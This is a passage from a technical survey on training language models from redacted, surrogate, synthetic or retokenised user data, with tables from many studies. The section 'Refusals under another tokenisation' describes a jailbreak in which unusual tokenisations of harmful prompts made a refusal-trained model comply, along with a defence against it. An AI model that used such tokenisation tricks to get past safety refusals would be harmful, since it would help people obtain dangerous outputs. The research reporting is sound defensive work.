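Errors in redaction create more of these pairs. Zhou, Vanacore and colleagues (*Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring*, 2026) examined 1,000 tutoring sessions that a platform had redacted before sharing them. Of the 4,648 messages with redactions, 65% had lost something that was not personal. The software had apparently mistaken the last digits of a long division for a driving licence number, and the 180 in "180/pi" for a course number. A tutor's reply that uses such a number would then refer to something missing from the conversation.

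The software also missed names in 159 messages. Zhou and colleagues give examples of this kind of failure, such as catching "hey Olivia" but not "hey olivia". Software with this weakness could remove a name from the assistant's tidy reply but leave it in the user's hurried message. With other formats, it could remove the name from the prompt but leave it in the reply. More capable software also makes mistakes. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) reports that even the strongest language models missed or misclassified up to 20% of ambiguous names. In *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution*, Sadani and Kumar (2026) found that OpenAI's Privacy Filter missed about a quarter of the personal details in a set of computer-generated forms and pay slips.

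Because Zhou and colleagues could not obtain the original sessions, they had a language model infer the missing text or write surrogates from the surrounding conversation. This works well when the context determines the missing text, such as the result of 9351 ÷ 7. But if the student got the division wrong, the model might fill in the correct result, and the tutor's correction would then refer to a mistake that is no longer there. The team used the repaired sessions to compare redaction tools and did not train a tutor on them.

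### Labels that reappear in the output

A model trained on redacted text may also learn to write the redaction marks. The clearest demonstration comes from Landes and colleagues, who used MIMIC-III, a public collection of about two million hospital notes in which marks such as "[\*\*Doctor Last Name\*\*]" make up 6% of the text. They trained one copy of RoBERTa, a model that predicts missing words, on the redacted notes and another on the same notes with surrogates in place of the marks.

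They then gave both copies lines from the notes with the redacted parts blanked out. After "Dr.", the copy trained on redacted notes produced an asterisk, whereas the copy trained on surrogates produced "Jones". For a hospital name, the first produced "B s s Hospital" and the second "St Mary County Hospital". These few examples come from text the models had trained on, so they show that the marks can reappear but not how often. Another limitation is that RoBERTa fills in blanks and does not hold conversations.

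An assistant with the same fault might address a letter to "[NAME]" even though the user had given the landlord's name. Jathanna describes a similar letter addressed to "[PERSON]", but in that case the assistant copied the label from the prompt. A developer could reduce the risk by excluding labels in the replies from the training loss, much as Kyutai excluded audio tokens. The model would then not be trained to write the labels, but it would still learn to respond to prompts that contain them.

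### The comparison that Amazon left out

Besides prompting large models, Pal and colleagues trained two small ones, BART and GPT-2, on standard language tasks. They trained on either original or redacted text and tested three combinations of training and test text. The table gives BART's scores in per cent.

| Task | Original training, original test | Redacted training, redacted test | Original training, redacted test |
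|---|---|---|---|
| Is a film review positive? | 93.7 | 93.7 | 93.6 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 85.9 | 83.7 | 81.7 |
| Do two questions mean the same? | 90.4 | 88.5 | 83.8 |
| Reading comprehension | 74.9 | 57.7 | 60.2 |

Redaction barely affected the judgement of film reviews, because opinions seldom depend on names or dates. Reading comprehension scores fell by 17 points, but the cause is unclear. Redaction removed information from both the training and test passages, so it made the training worse and the questions harder. The model trained on original text did slightly better on the redacted questions than the one trained on redacted text.

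On question pairs, training on redacted text raised BART's score on a redacted test from 83.8% to 88.5%. The model had evidently adapted to the redaction labels, which doesn't help when users type real names.

Pal and colleagues left out the fourth combination, training on redacted text and testing on original text, because they "do not foresee any real-world use-case for it". But this combination arises when a company trains a model on its redacted chat logs and releases the model to the public.

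### Tests on unaltered text

Madaan, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Token Completion for Text Anonymization*, ran the missing combination by training models on altered text, training a control on the originals, and testing them all on original text. One task was coreference, working out which words refer to the same person or thing. It was scored by F1, which is high only if a system finds most of the right answers and gives few wrong ones. On clinical notes, F1 was 0.706 after training on the originals, 0.506 after training on masked notes, and 0.617 after training on notes with the best surrogates (replacements for the personal details). The best surrogates recovered a little over half of the F1 lost to masking.

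Coreference should get worse when several people share one label, so the direction of the result is what we would expect from the bar manager's log. The size of the loss is less certain, because scores for masked notes varied greatly between training runs, with a spread of 0.136. The team also had an existing model label the altered notes, to imitate researchers who receive only those notes and must annotate them, so some of the loss may come from worse labels. Labels from stored feedback would be better, because the users judged the replies before anyone removed the names.

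The drop in performance was much smaller for summaries of court cases. The control scored 40.5 on a measure of word overlap with human summaries, compared with 38.9 for the model trained on masked text and 39.2 for the one trained on surrogates. The differences were within the margin of error, perhaps because a short summary leaves out most names and dates.

An overall score can hide the damage done by removing personal details, as an earlier study shows. In *End-to-end speech recognition modeling from de-identified data*, Flechl, Yin and colleagues (2022) used about 1,000 hours of doctor-patient conversations. They removed personal details from the transcripts and replaced the matching sound with silence, then tried several ways of adding surrogates. They tested every recogniser on 73 hours of unaltered recordings. The table gives the error rate for all words and F1, out of 100, for common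 first names and for months and days of the week.

| Training data | Word errors (%) | First names (F1) | Dates (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original recordings | 11.8 | 77.0 | 96.4 |
| Personal details removed | 12.1 | 21.4 | 59.9 |
| Surrogates in a synthetic voice, rest of the turn original | 12.2 | 40.8 | 83.0 |
| Whole turn in a synthetic voice | 12.2 | 58.7 | 91.3 |
| Surrogates cut from other parts of the recordings | 12.0 | 42.3 | 93.9 |

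Removing the personal details raised the overall error rate by only 0.3 points, because they made up 1.4% of the words, but the recogniser became far worse at names. Training with surrogates recovered up to two-thirds of that loss. Names improved most when a synthetic voice read the speaker's whole turn. The cut-and-paste method did best on dates and worse on names, because the recordings contained many spoken months but few examples of any one name.

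This is a sound test of transfer for speech recognition because it has a real-context control and uses unaltered test recordings. However, speech recognition is an easy case for surrogates, because replacing "Michael" with "John" in both the audio and the transcript keeps the pair correct. An assistant's reply, by contrast, may depend on facts about Michael that aren't true of John.

Vakili and colleagues reach a more reassuring conclusion, but their design supports only part of it. They compared 30 combinations of model and data on five tasks with Swedish medical records, such as assigning diagnosis codes, and found no evidence of significant harm from surrogates at any stage of training. But they tested the models fine-tuned on surrogates using notes that also contained surrogates. They tested the effect of surrogates on real notes only for the earlier stage, general training on 2.8 billion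 words of hospital text. A model that had surrogates in general training and real notes in fine-tuning did about as well on every task as one trained on real notes throughout. User feedback enters during fine-tuning, which this result does not cover.

Vakili and colleagues summarise two older experiments in which systems learned to find personal details by training on surrogates and were then tested on real clinical text. Both found large losses. F1 fell from 0.862 to 0.728 in one, and the share of details found fell from 85% to 50% in the other. The diagnosis tasks depend much less on names and places, which may be why surrogates seem harmless there, but only a test on real notes could confirm this.

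### Why varied surrogates can beat natural ones

Sadani and Kumar compared two sources of surrogates for the same task of finding personal details. One was Faker, a program that picks values at random from lists or patterns. The other was a small language model, which wrote names, addresses and dates to suit the original, while Faker supplied the other surrogates. The documents with model-written surrogates read more naturally by an automatic measure. The researchers trained a recogniser on 160 documents of each kind and tested it on 40 original documents.

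| Training documents | F1 | Different names | Different addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.908 | – | – |
| Labels | 0.000 | – | – |
| Surrogates from Faker | 0.506 | 31 | 18 |
| Surrogates mostly written by a model | 0.346 | 10 | 6 |

The recogniser trained on labels found nothing, because it had learnt to detect the labels themselves. Training on the more natural surrogates worked less well than training on the random ones, probably because the natural ones varied too little. The language model used only ten names for 274 mentions of people, and it had copied the five most frequent from examples in its instructions. As with uniform synthetic speech, too little variety lets a recogniser do well in training using rules that fail elsewhere. Here it could memorise the ten names. With a longer list, it is more likely to learn cues that also work on unfamiliar names, such as capital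 letters or a position after "Employee:".

The experiment did not change variety and naturalness separately, so it does not show that naturalness is worthless. A quirk in how the researchers ran Faker also left the model-written set with about half as many different email addresses and account numbers, which may explain part of the gap. In Madaan and colleagues' coreference test, the more plausible surrogates scored slightly higher than clumsy ones such as "1- date" (about 0.62 against 0.58). Their method could draw on more than 90,000 phrases, so its plausible surrogates did not have to be repetitive. Sadani and Kumar suggest giving the language model more examples to draw on, or mixing surrogates from both sources.

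The "original" documents also came from templates and never described real people. The experiment therefore measures transfer from one artificial set of details to another, which may be easier or harder than transfer to real messages.

### Behaviour that depends on a personal detail

These experiments measured whether models could recognise words, find names, classify notes or summarise documents. None of them trained an assistant on users' feedback and then tested its behaviour on their real prompts. Hegselmann and colleagues came closest to measuring aligned behaviour, because inventing facts about a patient is a failure of honesty, but they studied shortened notes, not altered ones.

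Aligned behaviour can depend on a personal detail as directly as a name recogniser does. Suppose a 14-year-old and a 34-year-old each ask for a plan to lose weight quickly, and the approved replies are to give the adult a plan but to decline the child's request and suggest seeing a doctor. If redaction replaces both ages with [AGE], the prompts become identical, like the transcripts in the case of the distressed caller, and the model can't learn from them which users to refuse.

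Carelessly chosen surrogates, like randomly distributed voices, may do more harm. Landes and colleagues' software replaces each redacted age with a random number between 1 and 110. This would attach 85% of the refusals written for teenagers to an adult age and make refusals equally common at every age. Vakili and colleagues' software changes ages by a few years, which would usually preserve the difference between teenagers and adults but could turn 17 into 19. For this behaviour, it would be safer to replace an age only with another on the same side of 18.

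A developer therefore needs to know which details the approved replies depend on before deciding which ones to remove or replace. Pal and colleagues found that selective redaction can preserve most of the useful information. Claude's accuracy on arithmetic word problems was 96.9% with the original text, 90.1% when they removed only names, places and organisations, and 44.6% with full redaction.

To test transfer, researchers could train matched models on the original, redacted and surrogate versions of the same chats, then compare them on unaltered prompts. Some prompts should state the user's age, to show whether the model acts on it, and others should omit it, to show whether the model asks for it or makes one up.

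## Private prompts replaced by synthetic ones

Instead of changing details in real conversations through redaction or surrogates, a developer can discard the conversations and train on new prompts that resemble the real ones as a group. A language model called the generator learns what users tend to ask, then writes prompts that don't correspond to any particular real one.

The approach began at Google Research with Yu, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models*. They wanted to stop the workers who write or rate replies from reading users' prompts, and to stop models trained on those prompts from repeating them. GPT-3.5 flagged more than 6,000 possibly sensitive details in 12,472 real prompts that a chatbot site had published after trying to remove personal information. The team checked samples of these details by hand and found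 that between 21% and 41% were sensitive, depending on the category.

### What differential privacy limits

A generator can also memorise its training data. Yu and colleagues planted invented phone numbers and addresses among the real prompts. An ordinary generator reproduced some of those that appeared 10 or 100 times, but one trained with *differential privacy* reproduced none.

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one record can affect what a program releases. Let M be a program that involves some randomness, such as one that trains a generator and publishes its prompts. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set S of possible outputs,

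Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Epsilon (ε) limits the factor by which adding or removing one record can change the probability of any outcome, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. Suppose that, without Ana's prompt, the synthetic prompts have a one-in-a-million chance of containing her phone number. Including her prompt can raise that chance to at most 2.7 in a million if ε is 1, or about 400 in a million if ε is 6, plus δ in each case. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calls values of ε below 10 reasonable and values below 1 strong.

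The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. Yu and colleagues count each prompt as a record, so someone who types the same address into 50 prompts has weaker protection. Ponomareva and colleagues recommend treating all of a user's data as one record where possible.

### Google's method

Yu and colleagues started with 180,000 English prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They used only the first prompt of each conversation. The method has four steps.

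1. **Private fine-tuning.** The team trained LLaMA 13B to write prompts like the real ones. At each training step, the software works out how each prompt would change the model, shrinks any change above a fixed size, and adds random noise to the total.
2. **Generation.** The trained generator wrote one million prompts. This used up no more of the privacy budget, because anything computed from a private output without going back to the data has the same guarantee.
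3. **A noisy histogram.** The team sorted the synthetic prompts into 1,000 clusters by meaning. They assigned each real prompt to the nearest cluster, counted the real prompts in each, and added random noise with a standard deviation of 10 to every count.
4. **Resampling.** They drew synthetic prompts from each cluster in proportion to its noisy count, until they had 180,000.

If 3,600 of the real prompts fall in a cluster of Python questions and the generator wrote 10,000 such questions, resampling, the last step, keeps about 3,600 of them. This corrects the mix of topics without changing the wording of any prompt. It also adds little privacy loss, because the team releases only one set of counts. The total ε rose from 5.94 to 5.98, while MAUVE, a measure of how closely two collections of text match, rose from 0.912 to 0.975 out of 1.

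### The comparison with real prompts

The team had GPT-3.5 Turbo write replies to real and synthetic prompts, and trained copies of LLaMA 7B to imitate them. They then tested each copy on 800 real prompts it had not trained on. GPT-4 compared each copy's replies with those of a baseline, LLaMA 7B trained on prompts from FLAN, a public collection of language exercises.

| Training prompts | ε | Win rate against the baseline (%) |
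|---|---|---|
| FLAN (the baseline) | – | 50.0 |
| Synthetic, not resampled | 5.94 | 62.7 |
| Synthetic, resampled | 2.91 | 65.6 |
| Synthetic, resampled | 5.98 | 67.8 |
| Synthetic, resampled, 300,000 prompts | 5.98 | 68.1 |
| Real, ordinary training | – | 68.9 |
| Real, private training | 5.94 | 60.7 |

The real-context control, a model trained on real prompts without differential privacy, beat the baseline by 18.9 points. Training on synthetic prompts gave 94% of that gain with resampling and 67% without it. Resampling helped more than loosening the privacy budget, since resampled prompts at ε = 2.91 beat non-resampled ones at ε = 5.94. In direct comparisons with the control, the model trained on synthetic prompts won 48.0% of the time with resampling and 44.2% without it.

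On AlpacaEval, a set of public test prompts, the synthetic version scored slightly lower than the control, at 71.6% against 74.2%. Reinforcement learning gave similar results to imitation. Yu and colleagues trained a smaller model, Phi-1.5, using a public reward model to score its replies, and its progress on synthetic prompts closely followed its progress on real ones.

This is stronger evidence of transfer than most studies of rebuilt contexts provide, because the models were matched and the test prompts were real. However, it concerns general helpfulness, and the training used no feedback from the users who wrote the prompts. GPT-3.5 wrote every reply after reading the prompt that the model would train on, which avoids mismatches such as an old reply greeting Jack after software has renamed him Rose. But it also discards information that only the original user had, such as whether the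 suggested code ran on their computer.

### DPPrefSyn

Gao and Yang (2026), in *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, try to keep some of that feedback. Their method, DPPrefSyn, learns preferences from private pairs and applies them to public prompts, so it uses none of its privacy budget to imitate users' prompts.

It first turns each private prompt and reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents their meaning, and subtracts the rejected reply's embedding from the preferred one's. People who like short answers, for example, should produce differences that point in a similar direction. The method privately reduces each difference to 20 numbers, sorts the differences into five clusters and trains a small reward model on each. In a cluster with weights θ, the model predicts that people prefer y⁺ to y⁻ with probability

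σ( θ · [φ(x, y⁺) − φ(x, y⁻)] )

where φ is the shortened embedding and σ is the function used in DPO. A language model then writes five replies to each public prompt. DPPrefSyn picks a cluster at random, with larger clusters more likely, and uses its reward model to score the replies. The best and worst become a new preference pair, unless their scores are too close.

Gao and Yang trained Pythia-2.8B on the new pairs, first by imitation and then with DPO. They tested it on held-out prompts from the private datasets, and GPT-4o judged whether the model's reply beat the one people had preferred. The table shows the win rates in per cent.

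| Dataset | Untrained model | Real pairs, private training (ε = 2) | Real pairs, ordinary training | DPPrefSyn (ε = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant (general questions) | 2.11 | 6.18 | 8.20 | 11.04 |
| Anthropic-HH (helpfulness and harmlessness) | 12.14 | 37.02 | 38.72 | 56.48 |
| TL;DR (summaries) | 11.64 | 62.02 | 64.52 | 68.54 |

DPPrefSyn's advantage over training on people's real preferences more likely came from its better replies than from its preference data, which was a noisy copy of those preferences. LLaMA-7B-chat, a model that its developers had already aligned, wrote the replies. On Anthropic-HH, training to imitate the chosen replies was enough to reach 55.21%, and DPO added little more than a point.

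Gao and Yang tested this explanation on OpenAssistant at ε = 4. Private training on real pairs scored 6.12%. Replacing the replies in those pairs with new ones from LLaMA-7B-chat raised the score to 9.52%, which is 59% of the way to DPPrefSyn's 11.85%. They conclude that better replies do not explain the whole advantage. The remaining difference need not come from the preferences either, because the improved baseline still trained the full language model with privacy noise, which DPPrefSyn avoids. DPPrefSyn also used 52,000 prompts, compared with the baseline's 14,167, although it still scored 10.39% with the OpenAssistant prompts.

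Whether DPPrefSyn beats ordinary training on the real pairs can depend on which model generates the replies. In training Llama-3-8B, DPPrefSyn scored 60.25% with replies from Qwen-3-4B-Instruct but only 42.28% with replies from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, compared with 59.13% for ordinary training. A further control, choosing between the same candidate replies at random or with a public reward model, would show how much the private preferences contribute.

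Moving preferences to other prompts also assumes that people want the same things whatever they are asking about. This is plausible for a preference for short or friendly answers, but less plausible for a rule such as giving a diet plan to an adult but not to a 14-year-old. The new pairs can teach that rule only if the public prompts include both kinds of user. The candidate replies also limit what a pair can teach. In one of the published pairs, a user asks how to launder money and both replies refuse, so the pair can teach a model how to word a refusal but not when to refuse.

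### What happens to rare requests

Matching a distribution preserves common topics and their proportions. Safety behaviour often matters most for uncommon requests, such as a message from someone planning suicide or a new way of asking for help with a weapon. Differential privacy makes such requests hard to learn from because it limits each record's influence on the generator, which can therefore learn little from a handful of records. *Synthetic Text Generation with Differential Privacy* (2022), an earlier study of private generators, acknowledges that strong guarantees make rare patterns unlikely to appear in the output.

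In Google's method, an average cluster contains 180 real prompts, so noise of about 10 hardly matters. If a cluster contains only five, the noisy count will be zero or less about 31% of the time, and resampling will then discard the cluster. A more basic problem is that the clusters come from the synthetic prompts, so a kind of request that the generator never wrote has no cluster of its own. A veiled question about overdosing might count as an ordinary question about medicines, and resampling would then add another ordinary question.

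In *ContinuousBench*, Liu, Rosenblatt and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of loss with facts instead of requests. They invented a world of creatures, wrote roughly 200,000 short texts describing it, and asked questions whose answers each appeared in about one in 1,000 of the texts. Gemma 3 4B answered 96.4% correctly after training on the original texts and 92.5% after training on synthetic texts from an ordinary generator. With a private generator, it scored 13.7% at ε = 100 and 3.86% at ε = 10, compared with 1.1% for a model not trained on the subject. Yet the private texts still resembled the originals in style and subject, and MAUVE fell only from 0.83 to 0.73. A developer who checked only that resemblance would have missed nearly all of the loss.

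The team suspects that detail is lost because of the limit on how far each example can change the generator. Unusual words call for large changes, which the limit shrinks most. The limit may also remove detail by shortening the prompts, since Yu and colleagues found that a low limit made their generator write shorter ones.

A generator does not need private data to write about suicide, because its general training covered the subject. Synthetic prompts may therefore preserve familiar dangers better than they preserved the invented creatures. A newly popular drug or a new trick for getting round a model's refusals is more like the creatures, because the generator can learn of it only from the private prompts. Specialised fields may have a similar problem. *SynBench* (2025) reports that synthetic hospital notes closely matched real ones when generated without privacy protection (a MAUVE score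 of 0.96), but not when generated with it (0.01).

Some newer methods deliberately avoid rare texts. *Distributed and Private Textual Data Synthesis from Embeddings* (Bao, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that treats a text as rare if fewer than 100 others are close to it in meaning, and makes synthetic texts unlikely to come near it. This protects people with unusual problems from exposure, but removes their problems from the training data. The paper's quality scores count only the common texts, so they do not reflect this loss.

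DPPrefSyn can lose rare preferences in the same way. To limit the noise it needs, it discards any cluster with less than a ninth of the private pairs. In Anthropic-HH that is almost 18,000 pairs, so even a large group of people with distinctive views could have no reward model of its own.

None of these studies reports how a trained assistant treats rare, dangerous requests. Yu and colleagues could not have learned this from their data, because before setting aside test prompts they removed every conversation that a moderation tool had flagged or that contained redacted names. This cut the prompts from about 780,000 to 500,000. Even an unfiltered test could miss these requests. If one prompt in 2,000 comes from somebody in danger, a random sample of 800 has a 67% chance of containing none. A developer would need a separate test set of such prompts.

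One partial remedy is to keep more prompts from small clusters than the real proportions would give. This loses no privacy, but it works only if the generator wrote some. Another is to add public prompts, which can cover dangers that are already known. For Anthropic-HH, Gao and Yang took public prompts from SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset. Neither remedy helps with a danger that has so far appeared only in a few private conversations. To train on that, the developer needs permission to use those conversations, or someone who has read them and can write similar prompts without the personal details.

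## Agent logs saved as text and tokenised again

An agent's log can keep the full text of a conversation but not the tokens that the model read and wrote. To train on such a log, a developer must convert the text back into tokens (retokenisation), and these may differ from the originals. Much less information is lost than with redacted names or synthetic prompts, because the log keeps all the words.

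### One text, two token sequences

Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, give an example from Qwen2.5, a family of open language models. Its vocabulary has a single token for "The" and separate tokens for "T" and "he". The software that encodes text always uses the single token. The model chooses each token at random according to its probabilities, so it occasionally writes "T" and then "he". Both versions appear as "The" in a text log, so re-encoding the log gives the single token either way.

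Tokenising a saved log again rarely changes the tokens in the user's messages, because the encoder that produced them can reproduce them. It can change the tokens in the model's replies. In a long task, earlier replies become part of the context for later ones, so one changed token can alter both a reply and the context of everything after it.

*No More Retokenization Drift*, a post by Microsoft Research's Agent Lightning team on the blog of vLLM, a program for running language models, describes two further causes. Different programs may wrap the same messages in different formatting. Software may also convert a tool call into structured data and write it out again with different spacing, or with an error corrected. If the model left out a bracket and the software restored it, the developer trains on a correct call that the model never wrote, and training doesn't penalise the mistake. These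 two causes usually change the text as well as the tokens. When Dong and Qin rewrote nine tool calls in this way, the text of all nine changed.

### Why reinforcement learning needs the original tokens

In imitation, the developer chooses the text that the model should produce, so the standard encoding is a sensible target. Reinforcement learning instead adjusts the model according to how well its own replies scored, and many methods compare the probability of a reply now with its probability when the model wrote it:

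r = π(y|x) / π_old(y|x)

Here π is the model being trained and π_old is the version that wrote reply y in context x. If the model has not changed since then, r is 1. Training tries to increase the smaller of two quantities:

r · A  and  clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A

A is the advantage, which is positive if the reply scored better than expected and negative if worse. The clip function replaces a ratio outside the permitted range with the nearest limit, which prevents the model from changing too much at once. In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to work in a computer terminal and set ε to 0.2, so their range was 0.8 to 1.2. They calculated a ratio for every token, but the effect of retokenisation is easier to follow with one ratio for a whole reply.

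Suppose the software recorded that the model wrote a reply with probability 0.02. The developer re-encodes the text, and the same model gives the new token sequence a probability of 0.005. The ratio is 0.005 / 0.02 = 0.25, although the model has not changed. If the reply was good and A is 1, the smaller quantity is 0.25, so the reply gets about a quarter of its proper weight. If the reply was bad and A is −1, the two quantities are −0.25 and −0.8. The smaller is −0.8, a constant, so training does not discourage the reply.

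A small edit can cause a fourfold change, but this is not typical. *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob, 2026) measured how 526 ways of splitting a single token in the context changed the probability of a chosen continuation. The median split lowered that probability by about a tenth, and 39% of splits raised it. But splitting "river" into "riv" and "er" made one continuation about 56 times less likely.

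Some training software also recalculates the old probability from the re-encoded text. The ratio is then 0.005 / 0.005 = 1 even though the update applies to tokens the model did not write, so a ratio of 1 does not prove that the tokens match.

Giving the re-encoded tokens a different weight does not solve the problem in general. Dong and Qin prove this for a simplified model that produces one of four strings: aa, ab, ba or bb. Suppose ba has probability 0.3 and bb has 0.1, and training rewards ab. If each string is one token, all four share one probability distribution, and making ab more likely reduces ba by a larger factor than bb, so their ratio falls below 3 to 1. If each letter is a token, the choice after an initial b has its own distribution, which training on ab doesn't change, so the ratio stays at 3 to 1. The two results agree only if the weight is zero. The proof applies to models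 that keep each distribution in a separate table, and a neural network, which shares parameters across distributions, may behave differently.

### How far retokenisation moves an update

To measure the effect in neural networks, Dong and Qin had Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model, answer three-digit addition problems. They saved a copy of the model and calculated a training update from a batch of eight replies, using the tokens the model had sampled. From the same saved copy, they calculated a second update from the same replies with some tokens split in two. The text, rewards and advantages were identical, so the first update is a real-context control for the second. To judge the size of any difference, they also calculated a third update from a different batch of eight replies.

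An update is a list of changes to the model's weights, ΔW. The researchers measured the distance between two updates relative to their average length:

c = ‖ΔW₁ − ΔW₂‖ / ½(‖ΔW₁‖ + ‖ΔW₂‖)

They then divided the average distance caused by splitting tokens by the average distance caused by changing the batch:

R = mean c(original tokens, split tokens) / mean c(original batch, different batch)

R is 0 if splitting tokens makes no difference to the update and 1 if it moves the update as far as a new batch does. Splitting one random token per reply, or about one in 25, gave an R of 0.556. The update moved more than half as far as it would have with different replies, usually to different problems, even though the text was identical.

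The table shows R for four models on the addition task.

| Model | 3% of tokens split | 10% split | About a third split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.56 | 0.82 | 1.09 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.52 | 0.78 | 1.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.84 |

R also depended on which tokens they split. When they split one token per reply, R was 0.715 for the earliest token that could be split and 0.433 for the latest. Most of these experiments trained only a small set of added weights. When the researchers trained all of Qwen2.5-0.5B's weights, its average R fell from 0.764 to 0.511.

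Dong and Qin found that the shifts partly agreed in direction, so the effect could build up during training, whereas random shifts would tend to cancel out over many batches. On a scale where 0 means unrelated directions and 1 means identical shifts, agreement was 0.145 with a third of the tokens split, compared with 0.011 for the shifts caused by changing the batch. But they compared batches only at the same stage of training, so they do not know whether the direction stays the same as the model changes.

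### Why the practical harm can still be small

The researchers chose how many tokens to split, so R measures sensitivity to retokenisation but not how often re-encoding changes tokens. To measure that, they had the four models answer addition problems and school mathematics problems from GSM8K, then decoded and re-encoded more than 24,000 replies. On GSM8K, up to 5.2% of Qwen2.5-0.5B's replies changed. In every other setting, no more than 0.39% did. Affected replies had 2.6 changed tokens on average, so re-encoding altered at most 0.08% of all tokens. The smallest fraction in the table is nearly 40 times larger.

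The sensitivity experiment split one token in every reply in the batch. If only 5.2% of replies change, and the changes fall at random, about 65% of batches of eight replies contain no changed tokens, so their updates are exactly right. Re-encoding also merged tokens far more often than it split them. Of the 274 places where it altered the tokens, 201 involved merges and only eight involved splits. The team could not produce enough merges to measure their effect properly, but the few they had seemed to matter about as much per token as splits.

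An update can differ without being worse. For example, two batches of addition problems produce different updates, and both can teach addition. To test for harm, Dong and Qin trained 18 pairs of models on GSM8K. The models in each pair learnt from the same stored replies in the same order, but one received the original tokens and the other a version with a tenth of them split.

The model with the original tokens scored higher in 14 of the 18 pairs. Its average advantage was 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 3.8, so the average effect could be zero. The team's original plan excluded pairs in which the model with the original tokens scored below 10%. This removed two pairs and raised the advantage to 2.9 points, with an interval from 1.0 to 4.6. But the exclusion biases the comparison towards the original tokens because it removes only pairs in which they did badly, so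 the team gives more weight to the result for all 18 pairs. Training was also noisy. The gap between two models that differed only in the order of their training data had a standard deviation of 9.9 points.

The split fraction in this test was about 125 times the highest rate in the audit, which suggests that ordinary retokenisation does little damage to this kind of training. The evidence is weaker for long agent tasks. The audit covered only single replies to arithmetic and mathematics problems, whereas a terminal agent like T1 may write about 10,000 tokens in one task. At a rate of 0.08%, about eight of those tokens would change, and each change would alter the context of all later tokens. Agent logs also contain tool calls and formatting, which tend to change the text itself. The study also did not measure aligned behaviour, such as honesty or refusal.

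### Refusals under another tokenisation

Wolf and colleagues measured refusal, although they changed the tokens far more than ordinary logging does. They gave harmful prompts in unusual tokenisations to OLMo-2-7B, a model trained to refuse dangerous requests. The model gave no unsafe replies with the standard tokens. With random tokenisations that added 21 to 40 tokens to the same text, it gave unsafe replies in 22.8% of attempts. Searching for the most effective tokenisation raised this to 40%.

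The model had learnt to refuse a request under one tokenisation but often complied when the same text was tokenised differently. The refusal failed to transfer between two inputs that look identical to a person. Accidental retokenisation is unlikely to have the same effect, because it changes few tokens, and most of those are in the model's own replies rather than the user's request.

The team trained the model to respond to retokenised prompts as it did to the standard versions. The search-based attack's success rate then fell from 40% to 2%, and the model refused safe requests about as often as before, though it lost some accuracy on other tests. When the training used only harmless prompts, the attack still succeeded 31.5% of the time, so learning to read unusual tokenisations in general was not enough to preserve refusals.

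### Storing the token numbers

The simplest way to avoid retokenisation is to save the tokens when the model processes them. vLLM can now return the token IDs of the prompt and the reply alongside the text. Hugging Face's guide *Agentic RL* (2026) reduces the method to never re-encoding decoded tokens. The software keeps a running list of tokens and uses the decoded text only to identify which tool to call. It then encodes the tool's result and adds it to the end of the list.

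Developers can do this without rewriting their agents. *Polar* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places a relay between the agent software and the model. The relay passes messages in both directions and records the prompt tokens, the sampled tokens and their probabilities. *ProRL Agent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system from the same company, NVIDIA, that also passes tokens directly to the training software.

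*Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that saving only the reply's tokens can create a new mismatch. Suppose a model writes "having" as "h" and "aving". The agent software stores the text and tokenises it again for the next request, this time as "hav" and "ing", so those tokens are in the model's context when it writes its second reply. Some training systems put the original "h" and "aving" back into that context. The first reply is then trained on the correct tokens, but the second is trained in a context the model never received. A complete record therefore needs the exact prompt tokens for every request as well as the tokens of every reply.

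He and colleagues join two requests into one training example only if the tokens match exactly, and otherwise start a new example. Their coding agent produced an average of 2.4 examples per task, partly because it also summarised its history and delegated work to other agents. The drawback is that the computer processes some context more than once.

Yang and colleagues report that in a check of 1,402 examples, all the tokens they trained on matched the sampled ones. The check covers the replies but not necessarily their contexts, because their software makes the substitution that He and colleagues warn against. The average gap between the log-probabilities calculated during sampling and training was 0.013, compared with 0.021 without their corrections. Token storage alone can't be credited with this improvement, because they also fixed a second problem, in which the sampling and training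 systems sent the same token through different parts of the model. Some gap remains even with identical tokens because the two systems do their arithmetic slightly differently.

### When only text is available

Some model providers return text without token IDs, and many older logs contain only text. The developer can still tokenise the text again with the model's own tokeniser and formatting. Hugging Face recommends doing this with software written specifically for each model family. Such software can reproduce the formatting closely, but it cannot recover whether the model generated "The" as one token or two.

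Uncertainty about the original token probabilities matters little for much stored feedback. Imitation doesn't use them. Direct preference optimisation compares probabilities, but it calculates them from the same re-encoded reply, using the current model and the reference model. Reinforcement learning on the old replies is harder to justify, because the developer has no reliable value for π_old, the probability the original model gave the reply. A safer choice is to use the re-encoded conversation only as context, have the current model write a new reply, and save its tokens. The new reply then needs its own score, since the user rated the old one.

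## Agent histories replaced by summaries

Agents on long tasks often work from summaries of their own history, so a log that preserves every token of a session can still differ from what the agent received. A model's context window limits how much text it can accept at once. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes how popular coding agents handle this limit. At each step, the agent software sends the model the whole history of user messages, model responses and tool results. When the history grows too long, the software usually asks a model to summarise it, then continues from the summary. This process, called compaction, can happen many times in one session, and each new summary builds on the previous one.

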